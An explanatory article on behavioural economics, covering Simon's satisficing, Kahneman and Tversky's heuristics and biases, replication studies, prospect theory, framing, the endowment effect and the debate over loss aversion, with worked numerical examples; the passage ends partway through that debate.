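# Bounded Rationality, Behavioural Economics and the Nudge Debate

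## What are bounded rationality, choice architecture and nudges?

Behavioural economics draws on psychology to explain how people judge and choose. It starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people choose with limited information, time, attention and ability to calculate. They therefore rely on simple rules and respond to details that ought not to matter, such as which box on a form is already ticked. Choice architecture is the way options are presented. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any options or materially changing their cost. Since 2003 some economists and lawyers have argued that governments and employers should use nudges to help people do better by their own standards. Critics doubt that nudges achieve much, or that the people who design them know what is good for others.

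### The standard model of rational choice

The model that behavioural economists set out to amend describes a person who ranks her options consistently: if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water. She also attaches correct probabilities to whatever might follow from each option, and she takes the option that is best on average. In symbols, let P(s|a) be the probability that outcome s follows option a, and V(s) the value she puts on that outcome. For every option she works out

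V(a) = Σ P(s|a) × V(s)

and picks the option with the largest total. Take a commuter who cares only about her average travel time. The train always takes 40 minutes. The drive takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 70 on the fifth, which averages 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38 minutes, so she drives.

In *Behavioral Economics*, Richard Thaler (2016), a University of Chicago economist and a founder of the field, pointed out that the model's perfectly rational person also needs unlimited willpower, as well as unlimited brainpower, because she always does what is best rather than what is momentarily tempting. Few economists believe real people are like this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), which awards the Nobel prize in economics, described perfect rationality as a "common and fruitful" simplification, and Thaler argued that it became popular because rational models were the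 easiest to solve.

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of assuming that people optimise in 1953. He wrote that an expert billiard player plays as if he knew the mathematics of angles, so we can predict his shots by assuming that he does. Thaler replies that economics is supposed to cover everybody, not only experts, and that even experts fail when a problem is hard enough. A bright six-year-old can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, but even grandmasters don't play chess perfectly. If they did, every game between them would end the same way.

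### Simon's objection, and satisficing

Herbert Simon had made the point about difficulty decades earlier. His doubts went back to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–5, which he recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978). Two agencies ran the city's playgrounds together. They agreed on the aims but quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. The textbook remedy was to shift money until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. The managers could not do this because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either use. One manager thought of a playground as a green space in a grey city, the other as a place where children played under adult guidance.

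Simon developed this into a general argument in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). In the textbook model, a person making a choice must foresee every possible outcome, put a value on each, rank them all on one scale and know the odds. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He used chess to illustrate the burden, estimating that eight further moves by each side from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking for a line that led to a clearly won position rather than for the best move, he reduced the number he had to examine to below 100.

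Simon later called this way of choosing satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough, looks at options one after another, and takes the first that meets it. His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The seller has to answer each offer before seeing the next, and accepts the first that reaches $15,000. The standard rises when good offers come easily and falls when they do not, so a seller who began too high will not wait for ever.

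Any seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but rarely has both offers at once. Simon also worked out what a perfectly rational seller would do, which shows what satisficing gives up. This seller sets today's minimum price equal to the amount they can expect if they refuse today's offers and continue optimally. If there is a final date, the seller can calculate each day's minimum price by working backwards from it.

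Suppose, for example, that the seller has three days and gets one offer each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the third day, the seller must accept that day's offer.

- Reaching day three is worth $15,000 on average.
- On day two the seller should therefore refuse $12,000, which makes reaching day two worth $16,000.
- On day one the seller should refuse anything below $16,000, so only $18,000 will do. The sale as a whole then averages $16,667.

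A satisficer who takes the first offer of at least $15,000, or any offer on the last day, averages $16,333, which is 2 per cent less than an optimiser who does the full calculation. But the optimiser needs to know the odds of every offer on every remaining day, and real sellers do not know these odds.

With a badly chosen standard, the loss would be larger. How well satisficing works in a given setting is an empirical question, and *Satisficing* (2022) recommends answering it by testing rival strategies against each other on cases that were not used to tune them. In 1961 the economist George Stigler instead brought search into the standard model, in which a buyer keeps looking until the cost of one more look equals the expected gain from it. Simon thought this missed the difficulty, because someone who finds the original choice too complicated to optimise cannot optimise the search either.

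### Bias and random error

Many economists accepted all this but kept using the standard model. If satisficers err in no particular direction, their mistakes cancel out and the model still predicts the average correctly.

Whether that reply works depends on the kind of mistake. Mistakes can be random, or they can reflect a bias, which is a systematic departure from a stated norm. Suppose a thousand households guess the price of a new kitchen that will cost $20,000. If their guesses vary widely but average $20,000, the errors are random, and an economist who wants to predict total spending can ignore them. If the guesses average $15,000, the households share a bias of $5,000, and asking another thousand households will not remove it.

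In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's judgements contain biases, and traced many of them to heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information. For example, Americans tend to guess that gun murders outnumber gun suicides, although suicides are about twice as common. In *From Cashews to Nudges*, Thaler (2018) says the crucial part of the discovery was that such errors are predictable, because an economist can build a predictable error into a model. In an interview that Barry Ritholtz published as *Transcript* (2026), Thaler said that investors gain nothing from knowing that share prices are wrong, but would get rich if they knew which ones were too high.

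To call a behaviour biased, someone has to state the norm it departs from. "Most employees leave their pension contribution at the preset rate" is a descriptive claim that can be checked against payroll records. "They ought to save more" is a normative claim, which those records cannot settle because it depends on what the employees want from their money and what else they need it for. Much of the dispute over nudging comes from confusing these two kinds of claim.

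Thaler uses "normative" in a narrower sense, for theories of what a rational person would choose, with no moral judgement attached. He tells his business students to decide by the standard model but uses a different theory to predict what they will do. In his view, the basic flaw of traditional economics was to use one theory for both purposes. Simon distinguished the question of how a person should choose given her limits from the question of how to extend those limits. Someone may therefore fall short of the textbook ideal and still be choosing sensibly.

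### Choice architecture, designers, defaults and nudges

Choice architecture covers the order of the options, their wording, how easy each is to select, and what happens to a person who selects nothing. A menu is a restaurant's choice architecture, in Thaler's example, and the user interface is a phone's. Whoever sets it is the designer, though much of the literature prefers "choice architect". The designer may be an official, an employer, a company or the owner of an algorithm. The default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Membership of a pension plan is the default when an employer enrols new staff unless they object, but not when staff have to apply.

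Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the standard definition of a nudge in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge "alters people's behavior in a predictable way" without forbidding anything or changing economic incentives much (quoted in Congiu and Moscati, 2022, *A Review of Nudges*). *Nudging* (Sunstein, 2014) distinguishes nudges from mandates and bans, and from taxes and subsidies.

- **A reminder.** A clinic sends a smoker a text message the evening before a stop-smoking class that she has booked. This is a nudge. She can ignore the message, and cigarettes cost what they cost yesterday.
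- **A tax.** A government adds two dollars to the price of a packet. She remains free to buy one, but the measure works by changing the price, so it is not a nudge.
- **A ban.** A law stops shops from selling cigarettes. It removes the option, so it is not a nudge either.

The boundary between nudges and other interventions is less clear than these cases suggest, because effort can deter people just as a fee can. Automatically enrolling staff in a pension plan is a nudge if they can leave with one click, but not if leaving requires a notarised letter and a month's wait. Friction that keeps people from what they want or are entitled to is called sludge.

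The term "nudge" covers a wide range of measures. Sunstein's list of ten important nudges includes defaults, simpler forms, reminders, graphic warnings, disclosure of costs and messages about what most other people do. A preset pension contribution and a warning on a cigarette packet have little in common except that neither bans anything or changes a price, so good results from one are weak evidence for the other.

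A nudge does not have to benefit the person it influences. A tax office that rewords its letters to late payers is nudging them mainly to benefit the treasury. Libertarian paternalism is the view that designers should use nudges to steer people towards their own welfare while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

### How researchers measure the effects

The simplest measure is the change in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a pension plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which workers agree now to save more out of future pay rises. Thaler reports that at the first company to try it, the workers who joined went from saving 3.5 per cent of their pay to 13.6 per cent after four rises, a gain of 10.1 percentage points. The same change can be described as a nearly fourfold increase, which sounds more impressive. The figures compare volunteers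 before and after joining, with no randomly chosen control group, so some of the gain may reflect who volunteered.

To compare trials with different outcomes, such as savings and exercise, researchers convert each result to a standardised effect, written d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. Suppose nudged workers save 7 per cent of their pay on average, other workers save 6 per cent, and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. Then d = (7 − 6) / 5 = 0.2, which psychologists by convention call small. If savings follow a bell curve, the average nudged worker saves more than about 58 per cent of the other workers. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the same one-point gain would give d = 0.5, so readers cannot tell from d alone how much money people saved.

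Averages of published trials can also overstate an effect, because studies with positive results are published more often than studies without them, a tendency known as publication bias. For example, if a reminder truly raises attendance by 2 percentage points, five of ten trials might by luck show a gain of 4 points and the other five no gain. If journals publish only the first five, the published average will be 4 points, twice the true effect, even though no researcher misreported a figure.

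### A short history

Economists wrote about human weakness long before the standard model became dominant. Adam Smith remarked in 1759 that pain is nearly always a more pungent sensation than the corresponding pleasure. According to Thaler, economists lost this interest after the Second World War, when they turned to mathematics. Simon's papers of 1955 and 1956 opposed this trend but, as he later admitted, did not reverse it. The change came with Kahneman and Tversky, who published work on biased judgement in 1974 and a theory of risky choice in 1979. As a graduate student, Thaler had kept a list of things people do that economic theory rules out. He read Kahneman and Tversky's work and began publishing on the subject in 1980.

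The policy applications came later, and partly by accident. When Thaler and Benartzi presented Save More Tomorrow at a Chicago conference, the economist Casey Mulligan asked whether it was paternalism. Thaler improvised the phrase "libertarian paternalism" in reply, and Sunstein and Thaler (2003) defended the idea in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*. A publisher who turned down their book suggested the title *Nudge*, and the book appeared in 2008. Britain set up the first government unit for such methods, the Behavioural Insights Team, in 2010, and the United States followed. Thaler won the Nobel prize in 2017. According to the sales page for the final edition of *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2021), the book has led to more than 400 "nudge units" in governments around the world. University teaching has changed more slowly. Thaler's collaborator Alex Imas told Ritholtz that a microeconomics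 textbook today is basically the same as one from 1973.

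## How do people misjudge probabilities and quantities?

In the 1960s psychologists thought quite well of people's intuitive grasp of statistics. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments, which concluded that probability theory and statistics could form the basis of psychological models of how people make inferences. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) rejected that conclusion in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, arguing that people judge chances and quantities with a few heuristics that are usually quite useful but sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors. They compared these heuristics to the way people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This usually works, but on a hazy day a hill seems farther away than it is.

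The article described three heuristics: representativeness, availability and anchoring. The first two involve what psychologists later called attribute substitution. *Precise/not precise (PNP)* describes this as assessing something easier, such as a resemblance, in place of something difficult, such as a probability.

### Representativeness

People judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how closely he resembles its typical member. Resemblance is often a good guide, but it doesn't depend on how big the group is.

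Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested this on 171 people. They all read the same five personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a file on 100 engineers and lawyers. One sketch described Jack, a careful, conservative 45-year-old who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles. The researchers told 85 participants that the file covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other 86 the reverse. The participants then judged how likely each man was to be an engineer.

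The norm here is Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds runs:

odds after reading the sketch = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that an engineer would fit the sketch, divided by the chance that a lawyer would. Suppose it is 3 for Jack. In the first group, the odds that he is an engineer are 30/70 × 3 = 9/7, a probability of 56 per cent. In the second group, they are 70/30 × 3 = 7, a probability of 88 per cent. Whatever the likelihood ratio, the second group's odds should be 5.44 times the first group's.

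In fact the two groups' average answers were 50 and 55 per cent. One sketch, of a man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his job, so the right answers were 30 and 70 per cent, but the median answer in both groups was 50. When the participants had no sketch, they correctly answered 30 and 70. They evidently understood the proportions but largely ignored them once they had a description. The 1974 article said that people judged with "little or no regard" for the proportions. "Little" is more accurate, since the five-point gap between the groups' averages was too large to attribute to chance.

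A second experiment in the same paper gave more direct evidence that people were judging by resemblance. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how closely a fictional student, Tom W., resembled the typical student in each. Another 114 people, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The average rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. More than 95 per cent of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although other participants estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science.

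If people judge by resemblance, they should also overlook sample size, because a small sample can resemble the population as closely as a large one. Tversky and Kahneman told 95 undergraduates about a town with two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which had more days in a year on which over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. Fifty-three students answered "about the same", and 21 chose each hospital. The right answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples tend to differ more from the average. If boys and girls are equally likely, it will have about 55 such days a year and the larger hospital about 25.

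These results have mostly held up. The hospital question comes from a 1972 paper by Kahneman and Tversky. Other researchers later put nine problems from that paper to 623 people online and got the original result on eight of the problems. They had preregistered the experiment, meaning they put their plan on record before collecting the data.

The first Many Labs project, in which laboratories in several countries ran identical experiments, tested a related mistake (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). Participants imagined walking in on a man rolling dice and guessed how many times he had already rolled. Those who imagined seeing three sixes guessed higher than those who imagined two sixes and a three, as if a rare result had to follow many earlier rolls. The answers should not have differed, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. Among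 5,942 participants the effect was d = 0.61, close to the 0.69 found in the original study.

### The Linda problem

The best-known demonstration of representativeness concerns a fictional woman called Linda. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second.

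That answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose 1,000 women fit Linda's description, 20 of them are bank tellers, and 15 of those 20 are feminists. The probability that Linda is a bank teller is then 2 per cent, and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 1.5 per cent. In general,

P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, given teller)

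and the last term can't exceed 1. At best the two probabilities are equal, which happens if all the bank tellers are feminists.

Tversky and Kahneman tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to see this. They reworded the first option to say that Linda is a bank teller, whether or not she is also an active feminist, and 57 per cent of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked which statement people would rather bet on for a chance to win $10, 56 per cent of 60 students chose the feminist bank teller. Training helped more, and 36 per cent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) cites a 1988 experiment in which only 22 per cent of participants made it when asked how many of 100 such people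 fit each statement.

Some critics blame the wording, since "bank tellers and feminists" can also mean the two groups added together. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), a preregistered experiment with 1,032 people, each of whom answered only one version of the question. The average estimate of how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers was 9.9. It was 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" (d = 0.49) and 19.6 for the less ambiguous "bank tellers and are feminists" (d = 0.50). This error is milder than the one in 1983, because no participant judged both statements and contradicted themselves.

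The same participants also read about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. This time the effect vanished, and they estimated that 18.4 of 100 such people were Republicans and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists. Monin and Oppenheimer, in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling* (2014), had already urged researchers to use several versions of each story, so that a finding does not depend on a single version. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025) likewise replicated only some of four studies on how the phrasing of a question changes the probabilities people give.

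Marshall and Meins asked whether resemblance explains all such errors. In their three preregistered studies, 288 adults judged personality sketches and a game with poker chips. In the game, a single player wins by drawing a blue chip, while a team of two wins only if both members draw blue. Adults who made more errors about personalities also tended to make more errors about chips. But when 76 of them had to think aloud, they made fewer errors about personalities and no fewer about chips. Some people may handle combined probabilities badly whether or not a stereotype distracts them.

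### Availability

People who judge by availability estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but so are famous, vivid and recent ones. Availability is a likely reason Americans overestimate how common gun murders are relative to gun suicides, since murders get more news coverage.

Tversky and Kahneman tested the idea with words in their 1983 paper. They asked 52 people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. They asked another 53 about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and the median was 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second estimate should be at least as large as the first. The answers break the same rule as those in the Linda problem, but no stereotype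 is involved. In a separate test of how easily the words come to mind, students given a minute to list words produced an average of 6.4 ending in "ing" and 2.9 with "n" in sixth place.

Many Labs did not test availability, so its results neither support nor weaken this finding.

### Anchoring

In anchoring, people start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it towards a sensible answer, but they usually stop too soon. In the original demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent in a group that got 10, and 45 per cent in a group that got 65. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, so the two medians should have been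 about the same. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman's article gave no sample size.

People can also anchor on their own half-finished calculations. High-school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while others who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The true product is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring also made people too optimistic about plans. If a project has seven independent stages, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole project has a 48 per cent chance, but people's estimates stay too close to 90 per cent.

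Anchoring is a prime example of a robust effect. Klein and colleagues gave people a number that was too high or too low, then asked them to estimate one of four quantities. More than 5,200 people answered each question.

- Distance from San Francisco to New York: d = 1.17
- Population of Chicago: d = 1.79
- Height of Mount Everest: d = 2.23
- Babies born each day in the United States: d = 2.42

All four effects appeared in all 36 samples. If estimates follow a bell curve, even the smallest of the four effects means that the average person given the high anchor answered higher than 88 per cent of those given the low one. These anchors came from the researchers rather than a wheel of fortune, so participants could reasonably have taken them as hints, which may help to explain why the effects were so large.

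### Overconfidence

In this research, overconfidence means being more certain than one's knowledge justifies. Researchers measure it by checking calibration, the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right.

Researchers can test how well people judge their own uncertainty by asking them for ranges. For each of many quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing, a person gives a low figure that she is 99 per cent sure is too low and a high figure that she is 99 per cent sure is too high. If she is well calibrated, the true value falls outside her range only 2 per cent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman reported that in most studies it fell outside about 30 per cent of the time. People with statistical training also set their ranges too narrow, and rewards for good calibration did not eliminate the problem.

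They attributed this to anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and do not move far enough from it in either direction. To test this explanation, they asked one group to estimate 24 quantities, giving figures that it thought had only a 10 per cent chance of being wrong in a given direction. The true chance was 24 per cent. They then showed a second group the first group's median figures and asked for the odds directly. This group was slightly too cautious, giving an average probability of 34 per cent to events that happened 26 per cent of the time. Both the size and the direction of the error therefore depend partly on how the researcher asks the question. Many Labs did not include a calibration test.

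### Priming and ego depletion

Readers who have heard that "behavioural science doesn't replicate" are often thinking of two other lines of research, social priming and ego depletion. Social priming is the claim that incidental cues, such as a flag in the background of a photograph, shift people's attitudes or behaviour without their noticing. Ego depletion is the claim that self-control draws on a limited reserve, so resisting one temptation makes the next harder to resist.

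Klein and colleagues tested two priming effects in the same sessions as anchoring and found neither. The first was that a glimpse of the American flag would make Americans more conservative, and the second was that a faint picture of banknotes would make people more supportive of the existing social system.

| Effect | Original d | Many Labs d | Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction |
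|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, four questions | not comparable | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| Guessing earlier dice rolls | 0.69 | 0.61 | 83% |
| Flag priming (US samples only) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Money priming | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |

Differences between the effects explained most of the variation in the results, while differences between the samples explained almost none, so it is hard to attribute the failures to the choice of participants.

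In a preregistered study published in 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues tested ego depletion on 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories and found an effect close to zero (d = 0.04).

One reason for the confusion is that Kahneman described both ideas approvingly in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), alongside his own work with Tversky. The blog Replication Index later scored the book's chapters on how likely their findings were to replicate. A score below 50 means a finding is more likely to fail a replication than to pass it. The priming chapter scored 19, the lowest in the book.

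### Questionnaires, experts and stakes

Most of this evidence comes from short questionnaires, often filled in by students. Klein and colleagues chose tasks that were quick and would run in a web browser. People might do better at work, where they have more time, know the subject, and their mistakes have consequences.

Expertise offered little protection in the cases Tversky and Kahneman studied. Their joint research began with a survey of 84 people at psychologists' meetings in 1969, some of whom had written statistics textbooks. The respondents put too much trust in small samples. For the 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital physicians a medical version of the Linda problem. In one case, about a woman with a blood clot in the lung, physicians tended to rank "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than partial paralysis alone, because shortness of breath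 is typical of the condition and paralysis is not. Across five such cases, an average of 91 per cent made this mistake. Of 62 physicians asked afterwards, 60 said they had not taken "partial paralysis" to mean that the patient had no other symptoms. When another group of physicians were shown their own errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

Offering money has not eliminated these errors either. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up when a die with four green faces and two red ones was rolled 20 times. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, but its larger share of greens makes it look more typical of the die, and 65 per cent of the students bet on it.

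In Chicago Booth's *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better* (2025), Thaler and Imas say they know of no published laboratory finding that was overturned simply by raising the stakes, say from $10 to $100, or by studying related behaviour outside the laboratory. Both men have built careers on these findings, and the replications they list, such as those of loss aversion, concern what people choose rather than how they judge probabilities. A stake of $100 is also much smaller than what people have at stake in a mortgage or a pension.

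## How do people choose when facing risk, loss and delay?

Many people turn down a coin toss that would win them $150 on heads and cost them $100 on tails, even though they know the exact odds and would gain $25 on average. Economists traditionally explained such caution by arguing that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. That explanation works for large sums, but not for this bet. Someone with $50,000 would end up with either $50,150 or $49,900, and a dollar is worth almost the same to her at either level.

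*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) offered a different explanation, that people respond to changes in what they have rather than to how much they have in total.

### Prospect theory, step by step

A person facing a risky choice sees each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what she has now. The difference between winning $100 and $200 seems larger to her than the difference between winning $1,100 and $1,200, and the same goes for losses. She also gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion.

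Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, wrote this as a formula for the value v of a change x:

v(x) = x^a for gains

v(x) = −k(−x)^a for losses

The exponent a sets how quickly sensitivity fades as sums grow, and k measures loss aversion. To estimate them, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The median estimates were a = 0.88 and k = 2.25, so a typical student gave a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain.

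People also respond unevenly to probabilities. A rise in the chance of a prize from 90 to 100 per cent impresses them more than a rise from 60 to 70 per cent. In the formula, a decision weight w therefore replaces the probability p:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

The median estimate of c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With c = 0.61, a 5 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.13, an even chance gets 0.42, and a 95 per cent chance gets only 0.79. These weights describe how much a chance counts in a choice, so someone who knows that a coin is fair can still give heads a weight below one half.

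For the coin toss at the start of this section, the formulas give:

- Winning $150 has a value of 150^0.88 = 82.2.
- Losing $100 has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5.
- An even chance has a weight of 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss.
- The bet as a whole is worth 0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5 = −24.2.

She refuses because refusing is worth zero, which is more than the bet is worth to her. Loss aversion explains her refusal, because if k were 1 and everything else stayed the same, the bet would be worth 8.5 and she would take it.

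The estimates describe people only roughly. They imply that someone would need a prize of about $274 to risk losing $100, but when Tversky and Kahneman asked students directly, the median answer was $202.

For gambles with many outcomes, the 1992 version applies the weights to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least $50. Weighting each outcome separately, as the 1979 version did, could imply that people prefer a plainly worse gamble. The two methods work the same way for a bet with one gain and one loss.

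### Lottery tickets and insurance

Together, the value and weighting functions explain why the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. The students' median valuations of four gambles with $100 at stake show this pattern.

| Gamble | Average outcome | Students treated it as equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | +$95 | +$78 |
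| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

The 25 students overpaid for a long shot and for protection against an unlikely loss. They also accepted much less than $95 in place of a likely win, and chose to gamble rather than accept a sure loss of, say, $90. Of the 25, 22 showed all four tendencies. Some economists attribute such patterns to the complexity of the problems rather than to people's feelings about risk.

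Tversky and Kahneman also found uneven responses to probability among 156 money managers. In one problem, the managers chose between $25,000 for certain and a gamble on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The gamble paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Sixty-eight per cent chose the certain $25,000.

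The second problem was the same except that neither option paid anything if the index failed to rise by 30 points. Since this removed the same $25,000 from both options, the standard model implies that nobody should switch. Yet 77 per cent now chose the option with the $75,000 prize, and 53 per cent of the managers had switched to it. Giving up certainty bothered them more than the same reduction in a chance that was already small.

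### Framing

If people judge gains and losses from a reference point, wording that moves that point can change their choice. This is called a framing effect. In an experiment from their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine that they had just received 1,000 Israeli pounds and could choose either another 500 for certain or an even chance of another 1,000. 84 per cent chose the certain 500.

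A second group of 68 people imagined that they had received 2,000 pounds. They could give back 500 for certain or take an even chance of losing 1,000, and only 31 per cent chose the certain loss. Under the standard model, both groups faced the same choice, because the safe option left people with 1,500 pounds and the gamble left them with 1,000 or 2,000.

*The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes a more practical case from car insurance. New Jersey's standard policy was cheap and gave drivers a limited right to sue, but they could pay more for a full right. Pennsylvania's standard policy cost more and included the full right, which drivers could give up for a lower price. In 1990, John Hershey and colleagues presented each plan to a different group. Only 23 per cent of those who saw the New Jersey plan bought the full right to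 sue, while 53 per cent of those who saw the Pennsylvania plan kept it.

Losing a right may have seemed worse than failing to acquire it. But the two plans also differed in what a driver got by doing nothing, so this experiment is weaker evidence of a pure framing effect than the Israeli pounds experiment.

### The endowment effect

People often demand much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Thaler named this the endowment effect in 1980. To test whether it would persist in a real market, Kahneman and colleagues gave every other student in an economics class a Cornell University mug that sold for $6 at the campus bookshop. The students without mugs could then buy them.

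Because the 22 mugs were handed out at random, the researchers expected about half of them to change hands, which would take 11 trades. The four rounds produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, while the median buyer would pay no more than about $2.25 to $2.75. The students had just used the same procedure to trade tokens with a fixed cash value and had made almost exactly the predicted number of trades, so they understood how it worked.

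Another experiment, with 77 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada, tested whether buyers simply disliked spending money. Sellers received a mug and stated the lowest price they would accept for it. Buyers stated the most they would pay. A third group, the choosers, had no mug and said at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the money. The median prices were:

- Sellers: $7.12
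- Choosers: $3.12
- Buyers: $2.87

Sellers and choosers faced the same outcomes, a mug or cash, but sellers valued the mug more than twice as highly as choosers did. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that owners are reluctant to part with what they have, and attributed this to loss aversion.

Ownership does not seem to make an object more attractive. In a study of 63 students by George Loewenstein and Kahneman, those who had received a pen did not rate pens as more appealing than the others did. But 56 per cent of the pen owners kept their pen rather than swap it for two chocolate bars, while only 24 per cent of the others chose the pen over the chocolate.

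### A replication in 19 countries

The questions in the 1979 paper were hypothetical, and each had 64 to 141 respondents, mostly students and university staff. Ruggeri et al. (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They changed only the sums of money, to suit local currencies and current incomes.

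The original result reappeared for 94 per cent of the questions and in 12 of 13 theoretical contrasts, which are pairs of questions designed to reveal a departure from the standard model. The framing effect appeared in all 19 countries. However, 77 per cent of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

The results were weakest for the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses. One pair that tested it reproduced the original result in only 3 of the 19 countries. People had no clear preference in that pair for either gains or losses, so there was little preference to reverse.

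Ruggeri et al. also calculated that prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of people's choices and the standard model for about 44 per cent. Prospect theory was bound to do at least as well, because any choice that fits the standard model also fits some version of prospect theory. The 47 per cent of choices that only prospect theory could explain are stronger evidence for it.

Two-thirds of the participants had a university education and their median age was 29, so the samples were not representative of the many countries the study covered. It also did not settle whether people generally give losses more weight than gains, which is the most disputed part of the theory.

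### Is loss aversion real?

In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2017) argued that researchers continue to believe in loss aversion despite evidence against it. David Gal, a marketing professor, made the case to a wider audience in the Scientific American article *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*. He accepted that losses sometimes matter more than gains but rejected the idea of a general bias. He wrote that price rises do not affect shoppers more than price cuts do, and that telling people what they will lose by not buying a product is no more persuasive than telling them what they will gain by buying it.

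Gal and Rucker attribute the endowment effect to inertia. An owner keeps her mug by doing nothing, and people tend to do nothing unless they have a reason to act. The experiment at Simon Fraser University cannot rule this out, because sellers could keep what they had, whereas choosers started with neither the mug nor the money.

Several replies accepted part of the criticism. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, agreed that loss aversion is less universal and less firmly established than most researchers think. As summarised by BE Outlines (2019), they also argued that Gal and Rucker had played down some of the best evidence for it, namely that people avoid risky bets even when the odds are very favourable. *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), by Tory Higgins and Nira Liberman, argued that people may use more than one reference point at once,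 and that what they have now is not always neutral. For someone who expected a $5,000 bonus, a $3,000 bonus may feel like a loss.

Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, answered the critics with data from 17,720 people, including more than 3,000 millionaires. Some tests used small stakes, because critics had argued that loss aversion shrinks or reverses at that level. For example, 360 recent car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland were offered a series of coin tosses. Each toss could win them €6, and the possible loss varied from €2 to €7 between tosses. A buyer who would risk €2 but not €3 got a loss-aversion score of 6 / 3 = 2.

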